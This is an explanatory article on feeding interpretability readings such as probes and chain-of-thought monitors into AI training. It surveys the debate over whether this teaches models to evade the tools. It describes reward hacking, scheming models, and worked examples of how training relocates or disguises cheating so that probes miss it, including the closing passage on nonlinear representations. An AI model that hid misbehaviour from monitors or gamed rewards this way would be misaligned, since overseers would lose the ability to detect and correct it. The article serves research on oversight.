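# Using interpretability signals while a model is being trained

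## What interpretability tools read and where their readings can enter training

Interpretability tools help researchers work out how a neural network reaches its outputs by examining what happens inside it. Researchers usually apply these tools to finished models, but since at least 2017 some have also used the readings during training. A reading can lower the model's score, block part of a change to the model, or lead a developer to fix the training data.

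An interpretability signal is a number or label that a tool computes from a model's inner workings or written reasoning rather than its final output. One example is a score for how closely a chatbot's internal state resembles its state when it writes falsehoods. The chatbot's error rate is not an interpretability signal, because it is computed from the final answers.

People want to use interpretability signals in training because ordinary training grades only outputs. Very different internal processes can produce the same good output, so the grade can't show for certain which one the model has learned. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026), a forum essay on AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), starts from this problem. Goodfire's *intentional design*, an essay from an interpretability company, describes it in terms of control engineering.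 Developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the set-up and train again, but they can't steer during the run itself. Many people in the field still consider using interpretability signals in training dangerous, because a model trained against an interpretability tool may learn to evade it.

The names for this practice are recent and informal. Steven Byrnes uses "interpretability-in-the-loop training" for any set-up in which an interpretability system feeds into the loss or the reward (*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, 2026). "Training on interp" is the common shorthand. "Trace-aware learning" has no settled use.

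### One step of training

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. For example, a network that recognises handwritten digits takes a list of pixel brightnesses as input and outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit. Training repeats a single step many times.

The network first computes an output. A loss function then compares the output with the right answer and returns one number, which is large when the network did badly. The usual choice for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer: a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Next the training program computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Last, the program moves every weight a small distance in the direction that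 lowers the loss. In symbols,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau \nabla_\theta L$$

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and τ for the size of the move. The gradient exists only if the program can differentiate every operation between the weights and the loss, so anything that someone wants to put inside the loss has to be differentiable too.

Reinforcement learning suits tasks without a single right answer, such as writing a program that works. The model, called the policy, makes several attempts at the task. A reward function scores each attempt, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Because the update differentiates the policy's probabilities and treats the reward as a plain number, the reward can come from a software test, a human judge or another model. Reward hacking occurs when the policy scores well without doing what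 the task was meant to require, for instance by altering the test.

Large language models go through both kinds of training. They first learn to predict text from a huge collection. Developers then fine-tune them, which means training them further on smaller, more specific data, often with reinforcement learning at the end.

### What the tools read

As a network processes an input, each layer computes a vector of numbers called activations. Unlike the weights, activations change with every input. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a network computes in terms of such internals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) catalogues the field's unsolved questions.

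A probe is the simplest tool for the purpose. Researchers collect activations from inputs where a concept, such as deception, is present and from inputs where it is absent, then train a small classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier is often a weighted sum, which measures how far an activation vector points in one direction. A direction or pattern that corresponds to a concept is called a feature. A probe picks up whatever separated its two sets of examples, so if all the deceptive examples were also longer, it may partly be detecting length.

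A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which can be active at once. People or another model then label the features by examining the inputs that activate them, whereas a probe requires someone to name the concept beforehand.

The chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its final answer, is ordinary text, so reading it requires no special tools. A person or a second model can read it and mark the passages where the first model plans something unwanted. However, the written reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer.

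An interpretability tool doesn't have to be automatic. In a reply under his post, Byrnes says it could be a team of researchers who pause the model, study its activations for a week and return a score for scheming from 0 to 10. He concedes that training would take forever, but the loop would have the same structure as one that uses a probe.

### Where a reading can enter

A reading can reach a model under training at six places.

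- A loss term. The program adds the reading to the loss and differentiates through the tool, so that the gradient contains directions for changing the reading. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised image classifiers for sensitivity to parts of a picture that a person had marked irrelevant.
- A reward. The reading raises or lowers the score of an attempt in reinforcement learning. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* describes a policy that loses reward whenever a probe registers reward hacking.
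- An edit to activations during fine-tuning. Developers add or remove a feature inside the network while it learns, and leave the finished model alone. One could, for example, remove the feature for flattery while a model learns from customer-service conversations, so that the lessons do not build on it.
- A filter on gradients. The reading determines which weights an update may change. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests a method called gradient routing for this: rewards based on interpretability would update only the weights that hold a model's desires, and leave those that hold its beliefs alone. The commenter adds that such weights may not exist.
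- A choice of data. The reading leads people to add, drop or repair training material, and the updates themselves stay ordinary. A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* would watch an internal measure of reward hacking, halt the run when the curve rises, find the tasks that the policy had learned to cheat on, fix them, and rewind to before the trouble began.
- A choice among finished models. Developers train several and keep the one whose readings look best. Ross and colleagues generated sets of equally accurate classifiers for an expert to choose from.

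Byrnes's definition covers only the loss and the reward. The other four routes use the same tools and can serve the same purpose. The arguments for and against each depend on how much pressure it puts on the tool.

### Explanation losses, the oldest simple case

The work on explanation losses is old. The networks were tiny by present standards and classified images or short texts, and the interpretability tool was only a derivative. The work is still worth studying closely because every part of the loop is easy to see and the experimenters knew the right answer.

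Ross and colleagues open with a hospital model that predicted which pneumonia patients were at risk. The model had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did have a lower risk in the data because they had received better care from the start, but a hospital that relied on the model would have treated its most endangered patients last. An explanation of the model's prediction could reveal this fault, whereas its accuracy on similar data could not. Ross and colleagues wanted to correct the fault as well as find it.

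Their explanation is the input gradient. Where the gradient used for training describes how the loss changes with each weight, the input gradient describes how the output changes with each part of the input. If a slightly brighter pixel in the corner would shift the network's answer a good deal, the input gradient is large there. A person marks the parts that ought not to matter, and training minimises

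$$L = \sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first sum is the ordinary cross-entropy, where y is 1 if k is the right class for example n and 0 otherwise, and ŷ is the probability the network gives class k. The second is the explanation term. A is 1 where the person has marked part d of example n as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, so the term adds up the squared input gradients on the marked parts only. λ₁ sets how much this term counts relative to the cross-entropy. The last sum is a standard penalty on large network weights.

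To see what the middle term does, suppose a model has two inputs and two classes and gives the first class the probability p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A person marks x₂ as irrelevant. The derivative of log p + log(1 − p) with respect to x₂ is w₂(1 − 2p), so the penalty is λ₁w₂²(1 − 2p)². The model can reduce this penalty by shrinking w₂, which is the intended effect, or by keeping p near one half. The cross-entropy term discourages the second option unless λ₁ is so large that the penalty outweighs it. Ross and colleagues found that networks with an excessive λ₁ did no better than random guessing, and they advise raising it only until the two terms are of similar size.

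Training penalises gradients on the irrelevant parts of the input instead of rewarding them on the relevant parts, because nobody knows how large the gradient on a relevant part should be. When the network's confidence in an answer is very high, small changes to the input barely move the output, so the gradient is rightly small even on the pixels that matter.

The best-known test is Decoy MNIST, a modified version of a standard set of handwritten digits. Ross and colleagues put a small grey square in a random corner of every image. Its shade depended on the digit in the training images (255 − 25y for the digit y) and was random in the test images. An ordinarily trained network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for the same network on digits without squares. Test accuracy returned to 96% when they marked the squares as irrelevant and switched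 on the explanation term.

Marking a small share of the examples can be enough. On a toy set of coloured images that a network could sort by either of two rules, marking about 5% of the examples made the network switch from the rule it normally learned to the other. When every batch included some marked examples, marking 50 in total, or 0.2% of the set, was enough.

When nobody can say in advance which parts of the input are irrelevant, Ross and colleagues train one network, mark the inputs it was most sensitive to, and train another with a loss that penalises it for using them. They repeat this to produce a series of networks that are accurate for different reasons, and an expert picks among them. On Decoy MNIST, one round was enough to recover the baseline, though in some of the last rounds the networks started to rely on the grey squares again.

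### Explanatory interactive learning

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) later added a person to the training process, using a procedure called explanatory interactive learning. The model shows the user a prediction and an explanation for it. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the user corrects the explanation, a case that earlier interactive methods could not handle.

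Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, compared two ways of acting on the correction, using small pictures of clothing with decoy pixels. Without corrections the network scored 48% on the test images. The gradient penalty raised this to 85%. Leaving the loss unchanged and adding three copies of each training image with the decoy pixels randomised also gave 85%, and adding one copy gave 82%. The same reading, an explanation that highlights the decoy, entered training through the loss in one method and through the data in the other. The data method also works for models that are not differentiable.

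Their main application was a network that classified sugar-beet leaves, photographed on plates of agar gel, as healthy or diseased. It reached 99% accuracy, which the researchers found suspicious, and its explanations highlighted the gel. They applied the penalty to the gradients of an inner layer instead of the pixels, a small step towards tools that read activations. Accuracy on the original kind of image fell to 95%, but the corrected network depended less on the background. When the researchers replaced the background with an average colour from the whole image, the corrected network scored 82%, while the uncorrected one dropped to 50%, which is chance.

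In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) directly examined whether the correction reaches the model or only the explanation. They trained networks with six such methods and then inspected them with three explanation tools, including tools that were not used in training. Their "wrong reason" score measures how strongly an explanation highlights the decoy. The table gives their figures for Decoy MNIST, with their own network.

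| Decoy MNIST | Ordinary training | Trained with the input-gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 78.9% | 98.8% |
| Wrong-reason score, input gradients (used in training) | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| Wrong-reason score, GradCAM (not used) | 38.7% | 13.3% |
| Wrong-reason score, LIME (not used) | 59.8% | 32.1% |

GradCAM builds its heat map from an inner layer, and LIME hides parts of the input and records how the answer changes. The tool used in training gives a wrong-reason score of zero, which Friedrich and colleagues call overfitting to the explainer. But the other two scores also fell by roughly half or more, and test accuracy matched that of a network trained without decoys. This suggests that the network did change, though by less than the zero implies. On a set of skin photographs, the wrong-reason scores fell but accuracy stayed at about 88%.

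Gains that seem to come from human corrections can also have other causes. One of the six methods improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points with correct markings and by 17.8 with arbitrary ones. Quintin, who reviewed this literature in a series of roundups on the Alignment Forum, describes a similar result for networks that answer questions about pictures, where random cues helped about as much as cues from people. He guesses that the penalty makes a network's behaviour smoother whatever the markings. A later study in the same roundup found that human markings do add something, provided the explanations reflect how the model really decides.

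Other work trains for the quality of explanations without specifying their content. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2020) adds a loss term that is small when a simple linear formula predicts the model's behaviour near each input. Explanations became at least 25% more faithful by that measure, and test accuracy rose slightly. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) blanks out the parts of each input with the smallest gradients and penalises the network if its output changes, which produced cleaner heat maps without human annotation. Both methods make the model easier to interpret, whereas critics fear that training on interpretability signals will make models harder to interpret. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) returns to explanation-based penalties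 on individual words or word pieces.

### Early proposals from alignment research

Quintin notes that many alignment proposals include a step where interpretability guides training, and that they usually assume tools far better than heat maps, able to follow a model's internal computation. He argues for studying the older methods because they already exist and because they are flawed, as he expects the better tools to be. He also proposes a stress test in which a network is trained on a task it can solve only by using certain parts of the input, and is penalised for any use of those parts that the tool detects. The accuracy that remains measures how well the network can still use those parts without being detected.

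In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher then at Anthropic, collected 19 arguments he had heard for why the field matters. One was to put interpretability tools directly into the loss function. In the ambitious version, the tool is so good that no amount of optimisation can game it. In the modest version, a model could game the tool, but doing so is hard enough that training tends towards models that do not need to. The list also includes milder uses, such as checking for misalignment early in a run and stopping the runs that look bad, which would let developers make many attempts without finishing every run. A more unusual proposal, credited to Tao Lin, is to use the length of the shortest explanation of a model's behaviour as a training loss.

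The boldest hope in the post, which Nanda attributes to other people, is that including an interpretability tool in the loss from the start of training would prevent deceptive models, which behave well under observation while pursuing something else. They argue that training would have to produce a clumsy deceiver before a skilled one, and that the tool would detect the clumsy one even though a skilled one might fool it. Each step towards clumsy deception would then raise the loss, so gradient descent would move the model away from it before it became a skilled deceiver.

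Both premises can fail. The tool may miss deception in its earliest and faintest form, when there are few examples to build the tool from, and a model may become skilled at deception without passing through a clumsy stage. Nanda himself doubted that a tool could stay reliable if models were trained against it, and preferred to save it for auditing the trained model. He argued that a model gets no feedback on how its internal thoughts look, so even one whose outputs deceive perfectly may have thoughts that are easy to read with a tool that wasn't used in training. Those who disagreed thought evasion might be easier than that. A model could act on habits prepared in advance and have no deceptive thought when it deceives, in which case an audit after training would find nothing. The post reports no experiments testing either view.

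## The argument that training on a tool makes it unreliable

The main objection to using interpretability signals in training is that a tool might not stay reliable once developers train models against it, a doubt Nanda raised in 2022. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. If a city pays for rat tails to get rid of its rats, people will breed rats. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) applies the law to lie-detector probes. These can detect dishonesty very accurately, which makes them attractive as a training penalty, but they may lose that accuracy during the training.

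Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stated the objection in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons he expects advanced AI to end in disaster. Training against a detector of unaligned thoughts, he wrote, optimizes partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He summed it up as "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He worries that people will have to succeed on the first critical try, and does not claim that anything on the list would be impossible to solve with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

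Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, turned the objection into a rule. When a model produces an output X by a method M, and developers study M with a technique T, he says, "You train on [X]. Only [X]. Never [M], never [T]." His reason is that developers use T to find out when a model is misbehaving, and they lose that ability if the model learns to defeat T. He wrote the post in response to OpenAI's experiments on written reasoning, and opponents of training on M or T now commonly use the post's title as the name for that practice.

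### The argument step by step

Suppose a coding model sometimes cheats by altering the tests it has to pass, and a probe detects most of the cheating. The argument concerns what happens when developers subtract the probe's reading from the reward.

1. The tool is an imperfect proxy. The probe reads a pattern in the activations that usually accompanies cheating, and some cheating occurs without the pattern.
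2. Training rewards whatever lowers the reading. The probe gives the same score to a model that has stopped cheating and to one that cheats without the pattern.
3. Some changes lower the reading without changing the behaviour. The model might, for example, come to represent altering a test as routine maintenance.
4. Training will find such changes, because cheating that escapes the probe still earns the reward for passing the tests.
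5. So the reading falls while the cheating continues, and the probe fails in the cases for which the developers wanted it.

This outcome is usually called obfuscation. It can happen even if the model doesn't know about the probe or want to evade it. It is also worse than an ordinary loss of accuracy. Before training, a probe might miss 10% of cheating, spread across a mix of cases. After training against the probe, most of the remaining cheating is of the kinds it misses, so developers can no longer learn much from a low reading.

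### Selection over many rounds

Another version of the argument compares training with natural selection. Training for capability keeps producing new habits, some of them bad, and training against the tool removes only the bad habits that the tool detects. Further capability training then builds on the habits that survive. After many rounds, the only misbehaviour left is what the tool has failed to detect.

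If a robot measured activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in anger, and removed the angriest half of humanity each time the population passed a million, the first removal would leave a calmer population. After many removals, anger would have evolved to depend on some region that the robot doesn't measure, and people would be as angry as they were at the start.

In this version of the argument, most of the harm comes from repeatedly training against the tool. That suggests training against it only once, after all capability training has ended, and keeping a copy of the model from before that training for evaluation. This is the opposite order from first training a model to be honest and harmless, then using reinforcement learning to make it better at hard tasks. But "once" is hard to define, because a single phase of reinforcement learning already consists of thousands of rounds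 of trial and selection.

Training can also select for low readings without rewarding them. Mowshowitz thinks that keeping the tool out of the reward is much easier than avoiding indirect pressure, which he takes to include any use of a monitor's findings that affects the model being trained or any other model. He says that selection pressure remains even if no gradient can reach the chain of thought. The OpenAI researchers he discusses raise a milder form of this concern. If developers repair only the faulty tasks that a monitor flags, they may push the model towards cheats that the monitor cannot find. The researchers had seen no evidence of this effect.

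Applied strictly, this argument would also rule out the mildest way to use interpretability in training, in which people fix the data based on a tool's readings. It is hard to accept a rule that strict, because a developer who never acts on a reading gains nothing from having it.

### What pruning does to the odds

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, expresses the argument in terms of probabilities. Scheming here means pretending to share the developers' aims while pursuing others. The post sorts the models that training might produce into three kinds. An aligned model (A) behaves as the developers want and does not deceive them. A weak schemer (W) is misaligned, and the monitor catches it at least some of the time. A strong schemer (S) is misaligned and escapes the monitor.

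Suppose that training against the monitor removes every weak schemer and does nothing else. The two remaining probabilities must still add up to one, so both grow in proportion:

$$P(S \mid \text{training}) = \frac{P(S)}{P(A) + P(S)}$$

Suppose the process would have produced an aligned model with probability 50%, a weak schemer with 40% and a strong schemer with 10%. After pruning removes the weak schemer, the chance of an aligned model rises to 0.5/0.6, or 83%, and the chance of a strong schemer rises to 0.1/0.6, or 17%.

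The total chance of misalignment has fallen from 50% to 17%, but whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the weak schemers would have done. If the developers would have caught and controlled them, those 40% did limited harm, and the rise from 10% to 17% matters more. The post takes this view and concludes that, under these assumptions, developers worried about catastrophe should almost never train against such a monitor.

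A commenter on the post points out that developers could get the same filter without training against anything. Whenever the monitor caught a model, they would discard it and start the run again, and if the runs were independent the numbers would come out the same. So the rise to 17% is the price of replacing caught models by any method. Training against the monitor could do better or worse than that, and the post measures the difference with a generalisation coefficient, R. Let Q be the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. R is that ratio after training divided by the ratio before:

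$$Q = \frac{P(A)}{P(S)}, \qquad R = \frac{Q_{\text{after}}}{Q_{\text{before}}}$$

R equals 1 when training only prunes. It is above 1 if training favours aligned models, which could happen if the monitor reads activations and activations are hard to game. It is below 1 if training favours schemers, for instance because the monitor is easy to fool and the model gets rewarded for fooling it. Since only A and S remain after training, the chance of a strong schemer becomes

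$$P(S \mid \text{training}) = \frac{P(S)}{P(S) + R\,P(A)}$$

This is no higher than the original P(S) only if the denominator is at least 1. The three original probabilities add up to 1, so the condition reduces to the post's threshold:

$$R \ge 1 + \frac{P(W)}{P(A)}$$

In the example, the threshold is 1 + 0.4/0.5 = 1.8. The table shows how the outcome changes with R when the starting point is the same.

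| R | Aligned after training | Strong schemer after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 29% |
| 1 | 83% | 17% |
| 1.8 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 96% | 4% |

An R between 1 and 1.8 therefore means that training favours aligned models and still leaves strong schemers more likely than before.

The threshold rises with the share of weak schemers. If the process produced 20% aligned models, 70% weak schemers and 10% strong ones, R would have to reach 4.5. So the more often the monitor catches something, the more cautious developers should be about training against the monitor. The post explains that more examples of bad behaviour, though they ought to improve training, also specify in more detail which failures are detectable. It adds that the origin of the examples matters a great deal. Training on them may well work if they all come from one version of the model, but if many separately trained versions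 scheme, some of them would probably become strong schemers under the pressure.

Developers could estimate P(W) by running the monitor on several versions of a model, such as rejected release candidates. R is much harder to estimate. The post suggests building several monitors whose errors are unrelated, training against some and testing with the others, though the result might not carry over to situations nobody measured. One commenter doubts that anyone can build enough unrelated monitors at present, and adds that companies have an incentive to declare success and are hard to contradict once the most obvious measurement has stopped working. Another notes that researchers cannot make a strong schemer to practise on, since by definition they could not recognise it, though the border between weak and strong is probably blurred.

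The model still helps show where people disagree. Nanda's 2022 list includes the hope that clumsy deception would appear in training before skilled deception, and that training could stop it there. In the model's terms, this amounts to claiming that R is very large. A commenter on the post draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise, arguing that if a strong schemer has to start as a weak one, training against the monitor may be what gets it past the weak stage.

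The formula leaves out some considerations. Developers might keep a weak schemer even when R is high, to demonstrate the danger to governments or to estimate how often strong scheming occurs. They might train against the monitor even when R is low, if other safeguards make a strong schemer tolerable, or if they must soon hand over so much to the model that even a weak schemer would be catastrophic. The kind of misbehaviour also matters. For faults that are frequent and individually minor, such as a model quietly underperforming on purpose, one participant in the discussion considers it reasonable to train on whatever the monitor finds, because seeing the same failure repeatedly is of little use.

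### Whether internals differ from other training targets

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda (2026) replies that every training signal is an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and that training always rewards whatever satisfies the proxy. He says that people who accept this for outputs but forbid it for internals are making an "isolated demand for rigor". Whether internals become unreliable more easily than outputs is an open empirical question. Internals might also capture things that outputs cannot, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

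The charge of inconsistency does not apply to every critic. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay from April 2026, cites John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who objects to training on human ratings of outputs for the same reason. He argues that such training fixes some problems but also rewards bad behaviour that looks good, and that the remaining problems are harder to notice. He would rather understand a model's internal concepts well enough to write the right goal into it directly. His position, however, rules out most of the methods developers now use to make models helpful and harmless. The essay argues that those methods have worked fairly well so far.

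In a reply under Nanda's post, Bronson Schoen, a safety researcher, defends the distinction between outputs and internals against the charge that it is arbitrary. A model's output comes from its reasoning, which comes from its internals, so developers who train on outputs can check the result by reading the reasoning or the internals. Even if internals are no worse than outputs as a target, developers who train on them have no earlier stage left to check. If the bad readings then disappear, the obvious possibility is that the internals are now obfuscated.

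Nanda replies that "internals" covers many tools, which need not fail together. If training makes linear probes for one concept unreliable, non-linear probes may still work, and so may probes for other concepts. He also questions how much there is to lose, since he knows of no lie detector that he trusts and regards the uses of interpretability in AI companies' published safety reports as experimental. A critic could accept that assessment and still object that the tools may improve and that a habit of training on them would be hard to reverse.

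They also disagree about who has to prove what. Schoen expects companies to adopt any useful method until someone shows that it causes obfuscation, and calls this an inverted burden of proof. Nanda thinks obfuscation is the easier thing to show, and that outsiders could show it even if the method's developer never checked. He thinks a critic would also have to show that the method hadn't achieved its purpose, or that the tool it made unreliable was important.

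### Whether training finds the evasion

The fourth step of the argument, that training will find the changes that fool the tool, is the most open to dispute. Nanda points out that gradient descent generally finds the easiest solution. If a model can do well at its task only by defeating the tool, the tool has to withstand everything that training can produce. But if behaving as intended also works, the tool only has to be harder to defeat than good behaviour is to learn, which is a much weaker requirement.

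Suppose that cheating earns 1 point, training deducts 0.5 if the probe detects it, and an honest attempt earns 0.8 on average. Hiding the cheating avoids the deduction but causes mistakes that lose 0.3 points. Open cheating then earns 0.5, hidden cheating 0.7 and honesty 0.8, so training favours honesty. On harder tasks, where an honest attempt earns only 0.4, training favours hidden cheating, even though the probe is just as accurate.

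*Training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to...*, a short forum post, argues that the harm depends on how far a model can disguise a feature without damaging its own thinking, and on how strongly training pushes for the behaviour behind the feature. A simple probe would probably fail against a model that avoids being shut down because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. A tool might keep working if it captured the deep structure of the model's thinking and developers used it early to turn the model away from an inessential bad habit. The post recommends asking anyone who trains on probes why they expect the features to withstand training better than the misbehaviour does, and predicts that almost nobody will have an answer.

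The difficulty of hiding can also change during a run. Mowshowitz agrees that fooling a monitor is harder to learn than not cheating, and from this he predicts that the model will first get caught, then stop cheating under a little pressure, and then learn to cheat undetected under much more pressure, because that is the best strategy on a task where cheating increases the reward. In the example above, practice might reduce the difficulty of hiding from 0.3 to 0.1, which would make hidden cheating a better strategy than honesty even on the easier tasks. Good results early in a run are therefore weak evidence about how it will end.

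*The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden*, a literature review from July 2026, explains the conflicting experiments in much the same way as Nanda. It responds to Goodfire's announcement of a training platform that can use probes as rewards, which critics immediately called the forbidden technique. The review finds the blanket ban overblown. Probes stayed reliable when the task was to avoid stating falsehoods, because a model can easily do that honestly, by saying what it knows and admitting ignorance otherwise. When researchers rewarded a model for the behaviour that the probe detects, it had no honest way to score well and learned to evade the probe. The review leaves open what happens on tasks where honest solutions exist but are hard to find, which probably include many of the tasks on which developers most want to prevent cheating.

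The review also distinguishes between pressure that reaches the probe through its gradient and pressure that reaches it only through the reward. It finds the second less dangerous but does not treat it as safe, since models have learned to fool monitors of their written reasoning even when no gradient passed through the monitor.

Developers can weaken the pressure further by responding to a detection with something other than a penalty. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests having a second model describe the misbehaviour at several levels of generality and identify the principle it violates. The developers would then train the original model to reason from that principle, hoping that the lesson also covers versions of the misbehaviour that the monitor would have missed. In the pruning model, this is an attempt to raise R.

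### Using several tools at once

Even if a model can evade any single tool, it may not be able to evade many at once. The April essay describes each tool as setting a boundary around the behaviours it rates as good. Training against several tools pushes the model into the area inside all the boundaries, which contains good behaviour and whatever misbehaviour every tool misses. If the region of missed misbehaviour is small and far from anything the model would learn by small steps, training is more likely to arrive at good behaviour. The essay cites a few experiments in support, including one in which a model could evade a monitor of its code or a monitor of its reasoning, but not both together. It tentatively concludes that developers should train on some and perhaps many such signals. It favours doing so more for sloppy work and reward hacking than for scheming, and its preference is not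 to deploy a model caught scheming at all.

Combining several tools helps more when they miss different cases. Three detectors that each miss 20% of cases will together miss only 0.8% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they all miss the same cases. Even 0.8% is too optimistic for a model in training, because training favours the misbehaviour that all three detectors miss.

Critics in the comments object that a developer who trains on every available tool has no way to find out whether the training worked. One of them writes that if someone invented a new detector of dangerous misalignment tomorrow and trained hard against it, the obvious explanation for a clean reading would be that the misalignment was still there but the detector no longer picked it up. The essay's author answers that people can also judge a training set-up by reasoning about it. The author adds that parents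 do not usually hold back lessons in good behaviour so that they can test their children on them later, but concedes that the analogy is imperfect.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, takes a position between the two sides. In a comment on the April essay, he accepts that good behaviour during training is only a proxy, and he sees no strong principled reason to train on behaviour but not on reasoning. But he insists that developers keep at least one test of what the model is really thinking, and that they not train on that test or anything remotely similar. The July review treats this as the real limit, and would let developers train on any proxy as long as they keep unrelated measures for checking the result.

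The difficulty is then to show that the two tools are unrelated. They can be related because they miss the same misbehaviour from the start, or because training against one degrades the other, and a developer would have to rule out both. The review argues that training against probes carries less risk than training against monitors of written reasoning. Developers can fit new probes on different data, at different layers or after training has ended. But if training drives a thought out of the written reasoning and into the activations, no monitor that reads only the text will catch it. People also rely on reading the chain of thought directly, whereas nobody could already read raw activations. The review concedes that a penalty on probe readings also changes what a model writes, so the two kinds of tool may be more closely related than they seem.

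## How training pressure reaches the tool

How much training damages a probe depends partly on how developers use its output to update the model. They can differentiate through the probe or use its score only as a reward, and they can freeze the probe before training or retrain it as the model changes.

A little calculus separates the two routes. Suppose the policy writes a text y that earns a task reward R(y), and the probe gives the activations behind that text a reading s. The developers want to raise

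$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y) - \lambda\, s_\theta(y)\big]$$

where π is the policy with weights θ, 𝔼 is the average over the texts it writes, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The reading s depends on θ because the same text can produce different activations after an update. The full gradient therefore has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(y) - \lambda s_\theta(y))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(y)\big]$$

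The term with log π makes high-scoring texts more probable, so it changes what the model writes. The term with ∇s changes how the model represents a text it has already written. Using the score only as a reward keeps just the log π term, while putting the probe in the loss brings in the ∇s term.

A reward therefore doesn't directly affect the activations that a given text produces. They can still change, because the same weights produce both the text and the activations.

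| Set-up | What training can change | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiating through the probe | The activations on a given text, in whatever direction lowers the reading | Parts of the activations that the probe ignores, unless another part of the loss pushes on them |
| Score used only as a reward | Which texts the model writes | The activations on a given text, except as a side effect |
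| Frozen probe | Anything in the model, including where it keeps the information | The direction and threshold that the probe uses |
| Retrained probe | The activations that the next probe learns from | The fitting procedure, which finds the information wherever a probe of that type can read it |

Every actual set-up combines one of the first two rows with one of the last two.

### A two-number example

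In a simple example, a network's activation at some layer is two numbers, (h₁, h₂). The activation is (2, 0) when the model is about to cheat and (0, 0) when it is working honestly. A linear probe reads only h₁, so it returns 2 for cheating and 0 for honesty. Later layers carry out the cheat when h₁ + h₂ is close to 2.

The developers penalise the reading, but cheating still earns the task reward. On the cheating examples, the loss is roughly

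$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}h_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 + h_2 - 2)^2$$

The gradient of the penalty is (h₁, 0). It pushes h₁ down and does nothing to h₂. But once h₁ falls, the sum drops below 2, and the rest of the loss pushes both numbers up to restore it. With steps of size 0.5, the activation moves from (2, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 0.5), (0.75, 0.75) and (0.63, 1), and it eventually settles at (0, 2). (A real training program changes the weights, and the activations move with them.)

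The old probe now outputs 0 for both cheating and honesty, while the model cheats exactly as before. The information is still there, so a new probe fitted to fresh examples of (0, 2) and (0, 0) would learn to read h₂ and separate the two groups perfectly.

Real models do something similar. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) took two language models that readily answer harmful requests and fine-tuned them to lower a probe's harmfulness reading, with the gradient passing through the probe. When the probe was frozen, the penalty fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The evasion was even simpler than in the example, with the activations for harmful and harmless text both moving in the direction the probe scores as safe until the harmful ones crossed its fixed threshold.

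Training moved the activations for both harmful and harmless examples, but new linear probes could still separate the two groups. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The new probes scored 0.88 and 0.90 on the two trained models, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training.

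A frozen probe can also get worse when nobody trains against it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a probe while a model went through ordinary reinforcement learning on a coding reward. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714. With refitting at each checkpoint, the score fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. A decline in a frozen probe's score during a run is therefore not proof that the model has learned to evade it.

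### Retraining the probe during the run

If the developers refit the probe after every update, moving the information to h₂ avoids the penalty only until the next refit, when the probe starts reading h₂. The same is true of any other direction that separates cheating from honesty.

That leaves two ways to lower the probe's reading permanently. The model can stop cheating, or it can represent cheating in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Suppose the activation is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for cheating, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for honesty. Both groups average (0, 0), and no straight line separates them. Later layers could tell them apart by multiplying the two numbers, since the product is 1 for cheating and −1 for honesty.

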